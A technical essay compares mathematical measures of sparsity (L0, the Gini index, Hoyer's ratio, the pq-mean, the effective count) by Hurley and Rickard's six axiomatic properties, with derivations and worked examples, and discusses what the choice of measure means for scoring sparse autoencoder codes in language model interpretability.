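# Sparsity measures compared by their properties, and what this means for scoring sparse autoencoder codes

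## Sparse autoencoder codes and the problem of measuring sparsity

A vector is sparse when most of its entries are zero or close enough to zero to ignore. A sparsity measure is a formula that gives a vector one number for how sparse it is. Signal processing has dozens of these formulas, and they can rank the same two vectors in opposite orders. This disagreement has practical consequences for language model research, where researchers use sparse autoencoders to split a model's internal activity into parts that a person can read. They compare these autoencoders partly by how sparse their output is.

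### From activation to code

Each layer of a language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers called an activation. A single number in that list rarely has a single meaning. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one neuron that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model has more features to represent than neurons, so it stores each feature as a direction, which is a combination of many neurons, and the directions overlap.

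A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to undo this. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix of weights, adds a bias and sets every negative result to zero. The output is the code, a vector of N non-negative numbers. N is the width, usually many times the number of entries in the activation. Each entry of the code is a latent with its own direction in the space of activations, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by the value of its latent, then adds up the results and a fixed offset. The sum is the reconstruction, an approximation of the original activation.

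Take an activation of only three numbers, (3.1, 0.6, 0.7), and a dictionary of width 6. Suppose the encoder produces the code

(0, 3, 0, 0, 1, 0)

and suppose latent 2 has the direction (1, 0, 0) and latent 5 the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). Leaving out the offset, the reconstruction is 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 0.6, 0.8), and the squared error is 0.1² + 0² + 0.1² = 0.02.

With six directions in a three-dimensional space, though, other codes can produce the same reconstruction. If latent 1 has the direction (0, 1, 0) and latent 3 has (0, 0, 1), then the code (0.6, 3, 0.8, 0, 0, 0) gives exactly the same reconstruction with three active latents instead of two. Both codes have the same reconstruction error, so we can't use it to choose between them.

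The case for the sparser code rests on the hypothesis that a language model can represent a huge number of concepts, but only a few of them are present at any one token. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) give the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C", "noun" and a few more. If the hypothesis is right, we want a code that lists only those few concepts.

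Setting negative values to zero leaves small positive values in place, as Shu and colleagues point out, so it does not produce such codes by itself. The standard remedy is to add a penalty on the sum of the code's entries (its L1 norm) to the training loss. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. Real codes are far longer than the toy one above and have a smaller share of nonzero entries. The autoencoders released in *Qwen-Scope* (2026) for the Qwen language models have widths from 32,000 to 128,000 and a k of 50 or 100. At width 64,000 and k = 50, fewer than one latent in a thousand is active.

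### Comparing dictionaries at a matched L0

An autoencoder with more active latents per input generally reconstructs better, so researchers report reconstruction error together with sparsity. The error is often the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction misses. The sparsity figure is nearly always the mean L0, where L0 is the number of non-zero entries in a code. *D-Scope* (2026), a study of image generators, describes the usual calculation, which counts the positive latents for each token and then averages over tokens. Of two dictionaries with the same L0, the one with the lower error is considered better. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, argued that their JumpReLU design gives the best reconstruction at a given sparsity level. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise plots fidelity at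 target L0s of 80 and 160 for each dictionary size.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives figures for three released dictionaries, all trained on the same layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B model. One with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 42.0 leaves 24.5% of the variance unexplained. One with about 64,000 latents and an L0 of 38.0 leaves 21.3%, so the wider dictionary does better with slightly fewer active latents. A third, with about 16,000 latents, leaves only 20.6%, but its L0 is 81.5. Comparing its error directly with that of the 64,000-latent dictionary would be unfair, because it uses more than twice as many active latents.

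L0 also matters when autoencoders are compared on tests other than reconstruction. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for autoencoders that measure, among other things, whether single latents match known concepts. They advise running new designs at a range of L0 values, from 20 to 200, because many of the scores correlate strongly with sparsity. Otherwise, a new design might look better only because its codes are more or less sparse than its rival's.

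Comparing dictionaries by reconstruction error at a matched L0 has known faults. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both observe that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1, by having a separate latent for every possible activation, but would explain nothing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the comparison can also fail for dictionaries of ordinary size. They made artificial activations from 50 known features, with 11 active on average, so that they could build the correct dictionary by hand. At an L0 of 5, the correct dictionary had a squared error of 4.88, while a trained dictionary, whose latents were mixtures of correlated features, had an error of 2.73. The comparison would therefore have ranked the trained dictionary above the correct one.

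The alternatives also have problems. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, followed four deliberately different autoencoders through training and found that none of the SAEBench quality scores distinguished them as clearly as squared error did. Two of the scores got worse as training went on. So error at a given L0 remains a standard comparison, though L0 is one of many sparsity measures.

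### Few non-zero entries, or a few large ones

L0 expresses one idea of sparsity, that few entries are non-zero. A second idea is that a few entries hold most of the magnitude, whatever the others are. For the code (0, 3, 0, 0, 1, 0) there is no need to choose, since both hold. The ideas come apart when a code has a tail of small values. Here are two codes of width 8, each with entries that add up to 20:

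u = (5, 5, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0)

v = (17, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0)

| Code | Non-zero entries | Share in largest entry | Share in largest two | Share in largest four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u | 4 | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| v | 7 | 85% | 87.5% | 92.5% |

By the count, u is sparser. By the share of the largest entry, v is sparser, and by a wide margin.

The last column complicates the second idea, because u is ahead again there. Whenever one code has k non-zero entries and another has more, the k largest entries hold all of the first code's magnitude but only part of the second's. The idea that "a few entries hold most of the magnitude" therefore doesn't determine how u and v rank. The ranking also depends on how much weight large and small entries get, which varies between formulas.

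Two families of formulas build on the second idea. A concentration index, such as the Gini index that economists use for incomes, measures how unequally all N entries share the total magnitude. An effective count expresses sparsity as a number of entries. It equals k when k entries are equal and the rest are zero, and when the nonzero entries differ in size, it gives the smaller ones less weight. One version divides the square of the sum of the magnitudes by the sum of their squares. It gives 4 for u, the same as L0, and about 1.4 for v.

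Researchers in several fields have turned to these formulas because exact zeros are rare in their data. *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing*, a signal-processing paper, proposes the effective count above in place of L0, because L0 is just the length of the vector for a real signal with no exact zeros. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) uses two concentration indices on the raw activations of language models for much the same reason. Gao and colleagues scored their codes by L0, but used the effective count to measure how widely the effects of a latent spread. They switched off one latent at a time at a given token and recorded the change in the model's score for every word in its vocabulary, at that token and the ones after it. They used the effective count here because hardly any of these changes would be exactly zero. It came to 10–14% of all the entries,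 against 60% when they switched off ordinary channels of the model.

Sparse autoencoder codes contain thousands of exact zeros, so L0 is meaningful for them. Their non-zero entries also differ in size, so magnitude is meaningful too. With TopK, every code has the same L0 by construction, so the codes for two inputs can differ in sparsity only through how the magnitude is distributed across the k active latents.

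Sparsity measures can conflict in the same way in neuroscience. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, measured sparseness in simulated neurons by the fraction that were inactive and by how far a small subset dominated the response. They note that a population with a few strong responses and many weak ones is sparse by the second measure but far from sparse by the first. In their simulations, however, the two measures mostly rose and fell together. The first measure also depended on the threshold they chose for calling a neuron inactive.

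The choice of sparsity measure could change which of two dictionaries ranks higher. Suppose that dictionaries A and B have the same reconstruction error, so the sparser one ranks higher. A typical code from A has 40 active latents, all with the value 1. A typical code from B has 60, of which 20 have the value 1 and 40 have the value 0.05. A is sparser by L0, with 40 against 60, but B is sparser by the effective count, with about 24 against 40.

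Which result is better depends on what the 40 small values contribute. If they are leftovers that add almost nothing to the reconstruction, L0 penalizes B for activations that a threshold could remove. Some evidence suggests that real codes contain such leftovers: Gao and colleagues found that training with a light penalty and then cutting off the smaller activations is sometimes more efficient than training with a heavier penalty that reaches a similar sparsity. But if the small values mark concepts that are faintly present, a person reading the code has 60 latents to understand, and a result of 24 understates that work.

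### Across latents or across inputs

The same formulas can also measure how selective one latent is across many inputs. In a grid of codes with one row per input and one column per latent, applying a formula to a row measures how sparse the code is for that input, which neuroscientists call population sparseness. Applying it to a column measures that latent's selectivity, which they call lifetime sparseness.

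Work on autoencoders uses both rows and columns. Mean L0 is an average over rows. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses columns to compute each latent's activation frequency, the fraction of inputs on which the latent is non-zero. A latent that is zero on every input is dead, but researchers can't check every input, so they use a cutoff. *Beyond SAEs* counts a latent as dead if its frequency is below one in a million, while Gao and colleagues do so after 10 million tokens without an activation. In Gao and colleagues' runs without countermeasures, up to 90% of the dictionary was dead, and each dead latent adds a zero to every code.

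For counts, the two directions share an average, since the activation frequencies of all the latents add up to the mean L0. But very different grids can have the same total. Suppose there are four inputs and four latents, and every input activates only latent 1. Each code has one non-zero entry, but latent 1 is always on and the other three are dead. If each input instead activates a different latent, the codes are just as sparse, but each latent now responds to only one input in four. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, a study of visual cortex, reports that the two kinds of sparseness are surprisingly poorly correlated for some coding schemes.

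From here on, sparsity means sparsity across latents for one input unless stated otherwise, and a dictionary's score is the average over inputs. L0 is also computed across latents for each input. Zylberberg and DeWeese consider this kind of sparsity more relevant to efficient coding than lifetime sparseness, partly because lifetime sparseness changes with the measurement period.

### Hurley and Rickard's comparison and the sign of a measure

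In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008; journal version 2009), Niall Hurley and Scott Rickard tested about fifteen common measures against six properties they thought a sparsity measure should have, four of them from the economics of inequality. Hurley and Rickard started from the second idea above, that a vector is sparse if a few of its entries carry most of the energy. This affects how far their results apply to sparse autoencoder codes, which researchers usually compare by counting nonzero entries.

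Hurley and Rickard write S for a sparsity measure and choose its sign so that a higher S means a sparser vector. The discussion of the six properties below follows the same convention. Papers differ on the direction, even for the same formula. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* uses a ratio due to the computer scientist Patrik Hoyer, in a form that reaches 1 for a vector with one non-zero entry. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses one minus this value as a training penalty on each latent across inputs, so its version reaches 1 when all the entries are equal.

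L0 usually means the number of nonzero entries, so a lower L0 means a sparser code, contrary to the convention that higher values mean greater sparsity. To follow the convention, we can negate L0 or count the zeros instead, as Hurley and Rickard do. Both methods give the same ranking at a fixed width, but they can differ when the width changes. For example, going from (3, 1) to (3, 1, 0) leaves the negated count at −2 but raises the number of zeros from 0 to 1.

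## The six properties and how they depend on each other

Each of the six properties describes a change to a vector and specifies whether S should rise, fall or stay the same. None of the measures that Hurley and Rickard compared depends on the order or signs of a vector's entries, so we can sort the entries however we like and treat them as non-negative. In the formulas below, c = [c₁, …, c_N] is a vector with N entries, and c‖d is c with d appended.

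### Four principles from the study of incomes

Four of the properties come from the British economist Hugh Dalton. In *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes* (1920), he wanted general principles for testing the many inequality statistics then in use. An income distribution is unequal when a few people hold most of the money. Similarly, Hurley and Rickard consider a vector sparse when a few entries hold most of the total.

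Dalton began with transfers. Moving income from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality, and the effect is greatest when the transfer is half the gap, which makes the two incomes equal. For vectors this is Robin Hood:

S([…, cᵢ − α, …, cⱼ + α, …]) < S(c) whenever cᵢ > cⱼ and 0 < α ≤ (cᵢ − cⱼ)/2

Hurley and Rickard's formula requires α to be strictly less than half the gap, which excludes the transfer that makes the two entries equal. The version here follows Dalton and includes that transfer, because one of the proofs below depends on it. For a continuous measure, the two versions are equivalent.

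Scaling is the property that changed most after 1920. Dalton defined inequality through welfare, as the welfare that an equal split of the total income would produce divided by the welfare that the actual split produces. If welfare grows with the logarithm of income, this becomes the logarithm of the average income divided by the logarithm of the geometric mean. For two people with incomes of 10 and 1,000, the result is 1.35. If both incomes grow tenfold, it drops to 1.23, although one person still has a hundred times as much as the other. Dalton's second principle was accordingly that proportionate additions to all incomes reduce inequality. Hurley and Rickard use a revised form, which they take from a 1986 book by the statistician Barry Arnold, in which only relative wealth counts:

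S(αc) = S(c) for every α > 0

Next comes rising tide. Giving everyone the same extra amount reduces inequality, because the old differences become small next to the new total:

S([c₁ + α, …, c_N + α]) < S(c) for every α > 0, unless all the entries are equal

The exception is necessary because adding a constant to equal entries only rescales them.

Dalton's last principle concerns the number of people. If a country merges with an exact copy of itself, inequality stays the same. This is cloning:

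S(c‖c) = S(c), and likewise for any number of copies

### Two additions and a set of test vectors

Rickard and Fallon proposed the other two properties in a 2004 paper on the sparsity of speech. Bill Gates concerns one entry that grows while the rest stay fixed. For each entry cᵢ there must be some β > 0 with

S([…, cᵢ + β + α, …]) > S([…, cᵢ + β, …]) for every α > 0

The β is there because raising a small entry at first makes a vector more even. Only once the entry is large enough does further growth have to raise S. Babies covers newcomers with no wealth. Provided that the vector has a non-zero entry,

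S(c‖0) > S(c)

Hurley and Rickard check measures against short vectors, one pair for each property.

| Property | Before | After | S should |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robin Hood | [0, 1, 3, 5] | [0, 2, 3, 4] | fall |
| Scaling | [0, 1, 3, 5] | [0, 2, 6, 10] | stay the same |
| Rising tide | [1, 3, 5] | [1.5, 3.5, 5.5] | fall |
| Cloning | [0, 1, 3, 5] | [0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5] | stay the same |
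| Bill Gates | [0, 1, 3, 5] | [0, 1, 3, 20] | rise |
| Babies | [0, 1, 3, 5] | [0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 5] | rise |

The pair for babies adds two zeros at once, so it applies the property twice.

One of these pairs can prove that a measure lacks a property, but showing that it has the property takes a proof for all vectors. Hurley and Rickard define kurtosis, for example, as the sum of the fourth powers of the entries divided by the square of the sum of their squares. On the Robin Hood pair it falls from 0.58 to 0.42, as it should. But kurtosis lacks the Robin Hood property, because on another pair that they use, [0.3, 1, 2] and [0.31, 0.99, 2], a transfer of 0.01 raises it from 0.6565 to 0.6586. Proofs that a measure has a property become much shorter once we know which properties follow from others.

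### Bill Gates follows from Robin Hood and scaling

Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure that satisfies Robin Hood and scaling also satisfies Bill Gates. The proof uses Robin Hood in reverse. If moving magnitude from a larger entry to a smaller one lowers S, then moving it from a smaller entry to a larger one raises S.

We can show in two steps that [0, 1, 3, 20] has a higher S than [0, 1, 3, 5]. First, we take 62.5% of every entry in [0, 1, 3, 5] except the largest and add it all to the largest, which gives [0, 0.375, 1.125, 7.5] and keeps the total at 9. This raises S because every transfer goes from a smaller entry to a larger one. Then we divide the whole vector by 0.375 to get [0, 1, 3, 20], which doesn't change S, by the scaling property.

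The same steps work in general. Let T be the total of the entries, and let c_N be the largest. Taking a fraction Δ of each smaller entry leaves those entries at (1 − Δ)cᵢ and lifts the largest to c_N + Δ(T − c_N). Dividing by 1 − Δ returns the smaller entries to their old values, and the largest becomes

c_N + ΔT/(1 − Δ)

Raising the largest entry by a chosen amount α requires Δ = α/(T + α), which is 15/24 = 0.625 in the example. This fraction is between 0 and 1 for every positive α, so the argument covers increases of any size. If the entry we want to raise is not the largest, adding a big enough β first makes it the largest.

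The argument fails only when the smaller entries are all zero, as in [0, 0, 5], because nothing can be taken from them. Going from [0, 0, 5] to [0, 0, 20] just rescales the vector, so any measure with the scaling property must give both the same S, but the Bill Gates formula requires S to rise. Bill Gates therefore needs an exception for such vectors, much like the exception in rising tide. The exception does little harm, since these vectors are already as sparse as vectors of their length can be.

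Hurley and Rickard state the Bill Gates property in words and as a formula, and the verbal version is slightly stronger. It requires the distribution to become as sparse as possible as one person's wealth goes to infinity. The formula only requires S to keep rising, which it could do while levelling off below its maximum. A continuous measure that satisfies Robin Hood and scaling does approach its maximum for a given length. For example, dividing [0, 1, 3, A] by A leaves S unchanged and gives [0, 1/A, 3/A, 1], which approaches [0, 0, 0, 1] as A grows.

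### Babies also needs cloning

Deriving the babies property requires cloning, because it has to compare vectors of different lengths, and Robin Hood and scaling only relate vectors of the same length. Hurley and Rickard's proof is easiest to follow with the two-entry vector [1, 3].

1. Make three copies: [1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3]. By cloning, S is the same as for [1, 3].
2. Break up the third copy. Its 1 goes half to each of the other 1s, and its 3 goes half to each of the other 3s. The result is [1.5, 4.5, 1.5, 4.5, 0, 0]. None of these moves went from a larger entry to a smaller one, so S has risen.
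3. Multiply by 2/3 to get [1, 3, 1, 3, 0, 0]. By scaling, S doesn't change.
4. This vector is two copies of [1, 3, 0], apart from the order. By cloning, S is the same as for [1, 3, 0].

So S([1, 3, 0]) > S([1, 3]). For a vector c of N entries, we make N + 1 copies, add 1/N of one copy to each of the others, leaving zeros in its place, and multiply everything by N/(N + 1). This gives N copies of c and N zeros, which together make N copies of c‖0.

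Step 2 of the proof needs the equalizing transfer. The step begins by moving 0.5 from one entry to the other, which turns [1, 1] into [0.5, 1.5]. Undoing this move transfers exactly half the gap between them, so Hurley and Rickard's strict formula doesn't cover it.

### Rising tide follows from Robin Hood and scaling

Rising tide also follows from Robin Hood and scaling, although Hurley and Rickard list it as a separate property and prove it individually for each measure they credit with it.

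Adding 0.5 to each entry of [1, 3, 5] gives [1.5, 3.5, 5.5] and raises the average from 3 to 3.5. Multiplying by 3/3.5 restores the average and gives about [1.29, 3, 4.71]. Compared with the original, 2/7 has moved from the 5 to the 1, which is a single Robin Hood transfer, so S has fallen.

For the general case, let m be the average of the entries. After adding α to each entry, multiply by t = m/(m + α), which is a number between 0 and 1. Each entry becomes

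t(cᵢ + α) = t·cᵢ + (1 − t)·m

This is a mixture of the original vector with the uniform vector, whose entries all equal the average, m. Every entry has moved the same fraction of the way towards m, and because the total is unchanged, the losses from entries above m match the gains to entries below it. We can therefore produce the new vector by transfers from above-average entries to below-average ones. No entry crosses the average, so each transfer preserves the order of the two entries involved and lowers S.

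Dalton already made the core of this argument and called the principle of equal additions a corollary. He observed in a footnote that a series of transfers from richer to poorer turns proportionate additions into equal ones. He started from the premise that proportionate additions reduce inequality. Under the revised principle, proportionate additions leave inequality unchanged, and the transfers alone reduce it.

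The table in Hurley and Rickard's preprint is wrong about the ratio ℓ²/ℓ¹ (the square root of the sum of squares, divided by the sum). It lists the ratio as satisfying Robin Hood and scaling but not rising tide, a combination that the derivation rules out. On the test pair, the ratio falls from 0.657 to 0.637, as rising tide requires. The table is also inconsistent, because it lists Hoyer's ratio as satisfying rising tide. For vectors with the same number of entries, Hoyer's ratio gives the same ranking as ℓ²/ℓ¹.

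### Three properties carry all six

Robin Hood, scaling and cloning together therefore imply the other three properties, apart from the small exception to Bill Gates. Simple statistics show that Robin Hood, scaling and cloning are all needed. The table below gives before-and-after values on the test pairs for the standard deviation, the relative standard deviation (the standard deviation divided by the average) and the effective count introduced earlier (the square of the sum divided by the sum of squares). A lower effective count means a sparser vector, so it should move in the opposite direction to S.

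| Test pair | Relative standard deviation | Standard deviation | Effective count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robin Hood | 0.85 → 0.66 | 1.92 → 1.48 | 2.31 → 2.79 |
| Scaling | 0.85 → 0.85 | 1.92 → 3.84 (fails) | 2.31 → 2.31 |
| Cloning | 0.85 → 0.85 | 1.92 → 1.92 | 2.31 → 4.63 (fails) |
| Rising tide | 0.54 → 0.47 | 1.63 → 1.63 (fails) | 2.31 → 2.46 |
| Bill Gates | 0.85 → 1.36 | 1.92 → 8.15 | 2.31 → 1.40 |
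| Babies | 0.85 → 1.26 | 1.92 → 1.89 (fails) | 2.31 → 2.31 (fails) |

The standard deviation satisfies Robin Hood and cloning but not scaling, and it also fails rising tide and babies. The effective count satisfies Robin Hood and scaling but not cloning, and it also fails babies.

Dalton's example of a measure that lacks only Robin Hood is the relative mean deviation, which is the average distance from the mean, divided by the mean. Transfers between two people don't change it if both stay on the same side of the mean. Dalton points out that taxing people just above the mean to pay for comforts for millionaires would leave it unchanged, as long as nobody fell below the mean. For example, the mean of [0, 1, 3, 5] is 2.25, so moving 1 from the 5 to the 3 does not change the measure.

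### Which measures pass

In the November 2008 preprint, the Gini index is the only one of fifteen measures that satisfies all six properties. Hurley and Rickard's October 2008 workshop paper has the same result. The abstract of the 2009 journal version names both the Gini index and the pq-mean as satisfying all six. The pq-mean is minus the ratio of two power means of the entries, one with an exponent p of at most 1 and the other with an exponent q above 1. Pastor and colleagues (2015) report in *Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy* that, according to the journal paper's acknowledgements, anonymous reviewers suggested the pq-mean.

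Dalton's article compared seven statistics and ranked two joint first, each closely related to one of the two winners here. The relative mean difference is twice the Gini index, and the relative standard deviation ranks vectors in the same order as the pq-mean with p = 1 and q = 2. Proportionate additions leave both statistics unchanged, so neither satisfied Dalton's own version of the second principle, but both satisfy the revised version, scale invariance.

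The six properties together determine how a measure ranks two vectors only when transfers, rescaling and cloning can turn one vector into the other. Dalton noted that transfers give a certain ranking only if a series of them connects the two distributions. For example, transfers can't turn either of the earlier codes, u = (5, 5, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0) and v = (17, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0), into the other. A Robin Hood transfer can never increase the share of the largest entry or the combined share of the largest four, but the first share is larger in v and the second is larger in u. Rescaling and cloning don't help, because they preserve the share held by any given fraction of the entries.

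Measures that satisfy all six properties can therefore rank u and v differently, as two versions of the pq-mean do. With p = 0.5 and q = 2, u scores −0.35 and v scores −0.18, so v is sparser. Lowering p to 0.1 reverses the ranking, with u at −0.001 and v at −0.039.

A measure can be useful without having all six properties. In *Sparse Sources Are Separated Sources* (2006), Rickard wanted a sparsity measure that could show how best to prepare recordings of several people talking at once for separation. The method cuts the sound into short windows and splits each one into frequencies. Voices overlapped least with windows of 1,024 samples, or 64 milliseconds. Rickard applied eleven sparsity measures to speech at many window lengths to see which peaked at the same length. Four peaked at two or four samples, and five at 4,096 or more. Only kurtosis and a version of the Gini index based on squared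 magnitudes peaked at about 1,024. The Gini index did well, as having all six properties would suggest, but so did kurtosis, which fails Robin Hood, cloning and babies in the preprint's table.

### Deriving measures from axioms

Pastor and colleagues start from five axioms and ask what kind of formula satisfies them, rather than testing existing formulas against a list of properties. The axioms are continuity, symmetry (the order of the entries doesn't matter), Robin Hood, scaling and cloning. They derive Bill Gates and babies by the same steps as Hurley and Rickard. They also derive rising tide, but by a longer route through quasi-convexity, which holds that a mixture of two vectors is never sparser than the sparser of the two. Rising tide is the special case where one of the two is the uniform vector.

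The general claim about mixtures is false, however. One counterexample is the relative standard deviation plus a second term, which is the smaller of two gaps (from the largest entry to the average, and from the average to the smallest entry) divided by the average. This measure satisfies all five axioms. It gives [4, 1, 1] and [3, 3, 0] the same score, 1.21, but gives the vector halfway between them, [3.5, 2, 0.5], a score of 1.36. Rising tide still holds, because the direct argument through transfers needs neither quasi-convexity nor continuity. The false claim matters more for the main construction, where the paper uses quasi-convexity to argue that a sparsity measure is a ratio of two norm-like quantities. Its examples are the Gini index, Hoyer's ratio and the pq-mean.

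Pastor and colleagues also mark several of the 2009 proofs as corrected. The corrected proofs for Hoyer's ratio on Robin Hood and Bill Gates reach the same conclusions as before. Other corrections come from a change of formula. Hurley and Rickard find that the plain sum of the entries fails cloning, since cloning [0, 1, 3, 5] doubles the sum from 9 to 18. Pastor and colleagues divide the sum by the number of entries, so their version satisfies cloning, with an average of 2.25 both times. For the Gini index, the preprint's formula divides by N and satisfies cloning exactly. Pastor and colleagues divide by N + 1 instead, so their version satisfies cloning only approximately, with an error that vanishes for long vectors.

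Pastor withdrew the paper in December 2015 and later returned to the problem in *Constructing Measures of Sparsity* (2020). Its aim is a definition broad enough to generate all the measures useful in practice, yet narrow enough to preserve their fundamental properties.

Eamaz, Yeganegi and Soltanalian (2022) conclude in *On the Building Blocks of Sparsity Measures* that measures satisfying what they call proper sparsity axioms can only be built from vector norms, which is much like the 2015 construction. A norm is a measure of a vector's overall size, such as the sum of its entries' magnitudes or the square root of the sum of their squares. A single norm can't be scale-invariant, since doubling the vector doubles the norm, but a ratio of two norms can be. The Gini index also fits this description, because we can write it in terms of a weighted sum of the sorted entries, which is a norm, divided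 by their plain sum.

### Why cloning is arguable

Hurley and Rickard single out one of Dalton's four principles, cloning, as "somewhat controversial". They note that most measures of inequality satisfy it but most measures of sparsity do not. In the preprint's table, only two of the fifteen measures satisfy cloning: the Gini index and a measure based on the range of the data.

Hurley and Rickard defend the cloning property with an argument about sampling. As we draw more entries from one probability distribution, the measure should converge to a value that depends on the distribution and not on the number of entries. They tested this with a Poisson distribution with a mean of 5, and three measures converged: kurtosis, Hoyer's ratio and the Gini index. However, convergence is a weaker requirement than staying unchanged under cloning. Kurtosis, as they define it, halves each time cloning doubles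 a vector's length. It converges only because it shrinks towards zero, and it would do the same for any other distribution without extreme outliers.

The argument against cloning is that sparsity may depend on the number of entries in use, which cloning doubles. Pastor and colleagues describe this as a difference between relative and absolute quantities, using the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) as an example. Both need 50% of their entries for an exact representation, so a relative measure should give them the same value. An absolute measure should give them different values, because the first needs one entry and the second needs two. Pastor and colleagues classify entropy as absolute and note that their general entropy formula gives the same value when a zero is appended to the vector.

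Robin Hood, scaling and cloning together imply babies, the property that appending a zero raises S. So a measure that satisfies Robin Hood and scaling but ignores appended zeros, such as the effective count, must fail cloning.

Hurley and Rickard concede in their conclusion that cloning is "an arguable criterion for certain applications". They add that when the number of entries is fixed, Hoyer's ratio satisfies every property that the Gini index does. Cloning and babies don't apply in that case because they compare vectors of different lengths, and the other four properties all follow from Robin Hood and scaling. The effective count, with its sign reversed, also satisfies those four. The choice between a relative and an absolute measure matters only when vectors differ in length, as codes from dictionaries of different widths do.

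## L0, the count of non-zero entries

L0 depends only on whether each entry is zero. We can score sparsity by counting the zeros (N − L0), negating L0 (−L0), or negating the fraction of entries that are non-zero (−L0/N). These versions differ on the six properties only because two of the properties, cloning and babies, involve changing the length of the vector.

### Three ways of writing L0

Here are the values of the three versions on Hurley and Rickard's test pairs.

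| Test pair | S should | N − L0 | −L0 | −L0/N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robin Hood | fall | 1 → 1 (fails) | −3 → −3 (fails) | −0.75 → −0.75 (fails) |
| Scaling | stay the same | 1 → 1 | −3 → −3 | −0.75 → −0.75 |
| Rising tide | fall | 0 → 0 (fails) | −3 → −3 (fails) | −1 → −1 (fails) |
| Cloning | stay the same | 1 → 2 (fails) | −3 → −6 (fails) | −0.75 → −0.75 |
| Bill Gates | rise | 1 → 1 (fails) | −3 → −3 (fails) | −0.75 → −0.75 (fails) |
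| Babies | rise | 1 → 3 | −3 → −3 (fails) | −0.75 → −0.5 |

Where a version of L0 satisfies a property, it does so for all vectors. Multiplying by a positive constant never creates or removes a zero. Cloning doubles both L0 and N, so their ratio stays the same. Appending a zero adds one to both the number of zeros and N but doesn't change L0. So the number of zeros satisfies scaling and babies, the negated count (−L0) satisfies only scaling, and the negated fraction (−L0/N) satisfies scaling, cloning and babies.

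In their preprint, Hurley and Rickard say that ℓ⁰ satisfies scaling and babies. This holds for the number of zeros, which is how their table of formulas defines ℓ⁰, but their running text defines it as the number of non-zero entries. Negating that count gives a measure that fails babies. The preprint also misprints the cloned test vector as [0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 5], leaving out one 3 and one 5. With this misprint, the negated fraction of non-zero entries changes from −0.75 to −0.67 after cloning, so it would wrongly appear to fail the cloning property.

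The choice matters when dictionaries differ in width. Suppose one dictionary has 16,000 latents and an L0 of 40, and another has 64,000 latents and an L0 of 80. The first is sparser by the negated count, but the second is sparser by the number of zeros (63,920 against 15,960) and by the fraction of non-zero entries (0.125% against 0.25%).

No version satisfies Robin Hood, because a transfer between two active entries changes neither L0 nor S. But no version moves in the wrong direction either. A Robin Hood transfer can't create a zero, because the larger entry keeps at least half of the two entries' total. If the smaller entry was zero, the transfer makes it active, so L0 rises and S falls, as it should. For example, going from [0, 1, 3, 5] to [1, 1, 3, 4] raises L0 from 3 to 4.

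L0 also satisfies rising tide only when the vector contains a zero. Adding 0.5 to every entry of [0, 1, 3, 5] raises L0 from 3 to 4, but adding it to every entry of [1, 3, 5] leaves L0 unchanged. Sparse autoencoder codes almost always contain zeros, so L0 satisfies rising tide on real codes. It still fails Robin Hood on them whenever the transfer is between two active latents.

Pastor and colleagues reach a much more favourable result for L0 in *Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy*. They use the negated fraction of non-zero entries and conclude that it satisfies every property they test except Bill Gates. Dividing by N explains why it satisfies cloning and babies, but not why it would satisfy Robin Hood. Their definition of Robin Hood requires S to change, while their proof for L0 shows only that moving magnitude from a smaller entry to a larger one never lowers S. A constant function would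 also meet that condition. Their proof for rising tide concludes that S always falls, although one of its two cases leaves L0 unchanged.

These passes can't all be right, because any measure that satisfies Robin Hood and scaling also satisfies Bill Gates, and the negated fraction doesn't. Pastor and colleagues also wrongly list the fraction as continuous, on the grounds that Lp norms are continuous. As the second entry of (1, 0.001) shrinks towards zero, the negated fraction stays at −1, then jumps to −0.5 when the entry reaches zero.

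### Noise and the missing gradient

That jump leads to both standard objections to L0 in signal processing. The first is that L0 is sensitive to noise. If we add 0.001 to every entry of the code (0, 3, 0, 0, 1, 0), L0 goes from 2 to 6, although the vector has hardly changed. Hurley and Rickard conclude that noise makes L0 "completely inappropriate", and add that the usual fix, counting only entries above a threshold, depends heavily on the threshold. The second is that real implementations rarely produce exact zeros. For this reason Zennaro and Chen (2016), in *Towards Understanding Sparse Filtering*, consider L0 the most intuitive measure but "practically inadequate".

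He, Wang and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection in *Effective Sparsity*. They call L0 brittle and list noise, limited numerical precision and model errors as sources of tiny non-zero entries. They split standard test photographs into wavelet coefficients, which describe an image by its detail at several scales. Most of the coefficients were non-zero, but a small fraction of them carried most of the image.

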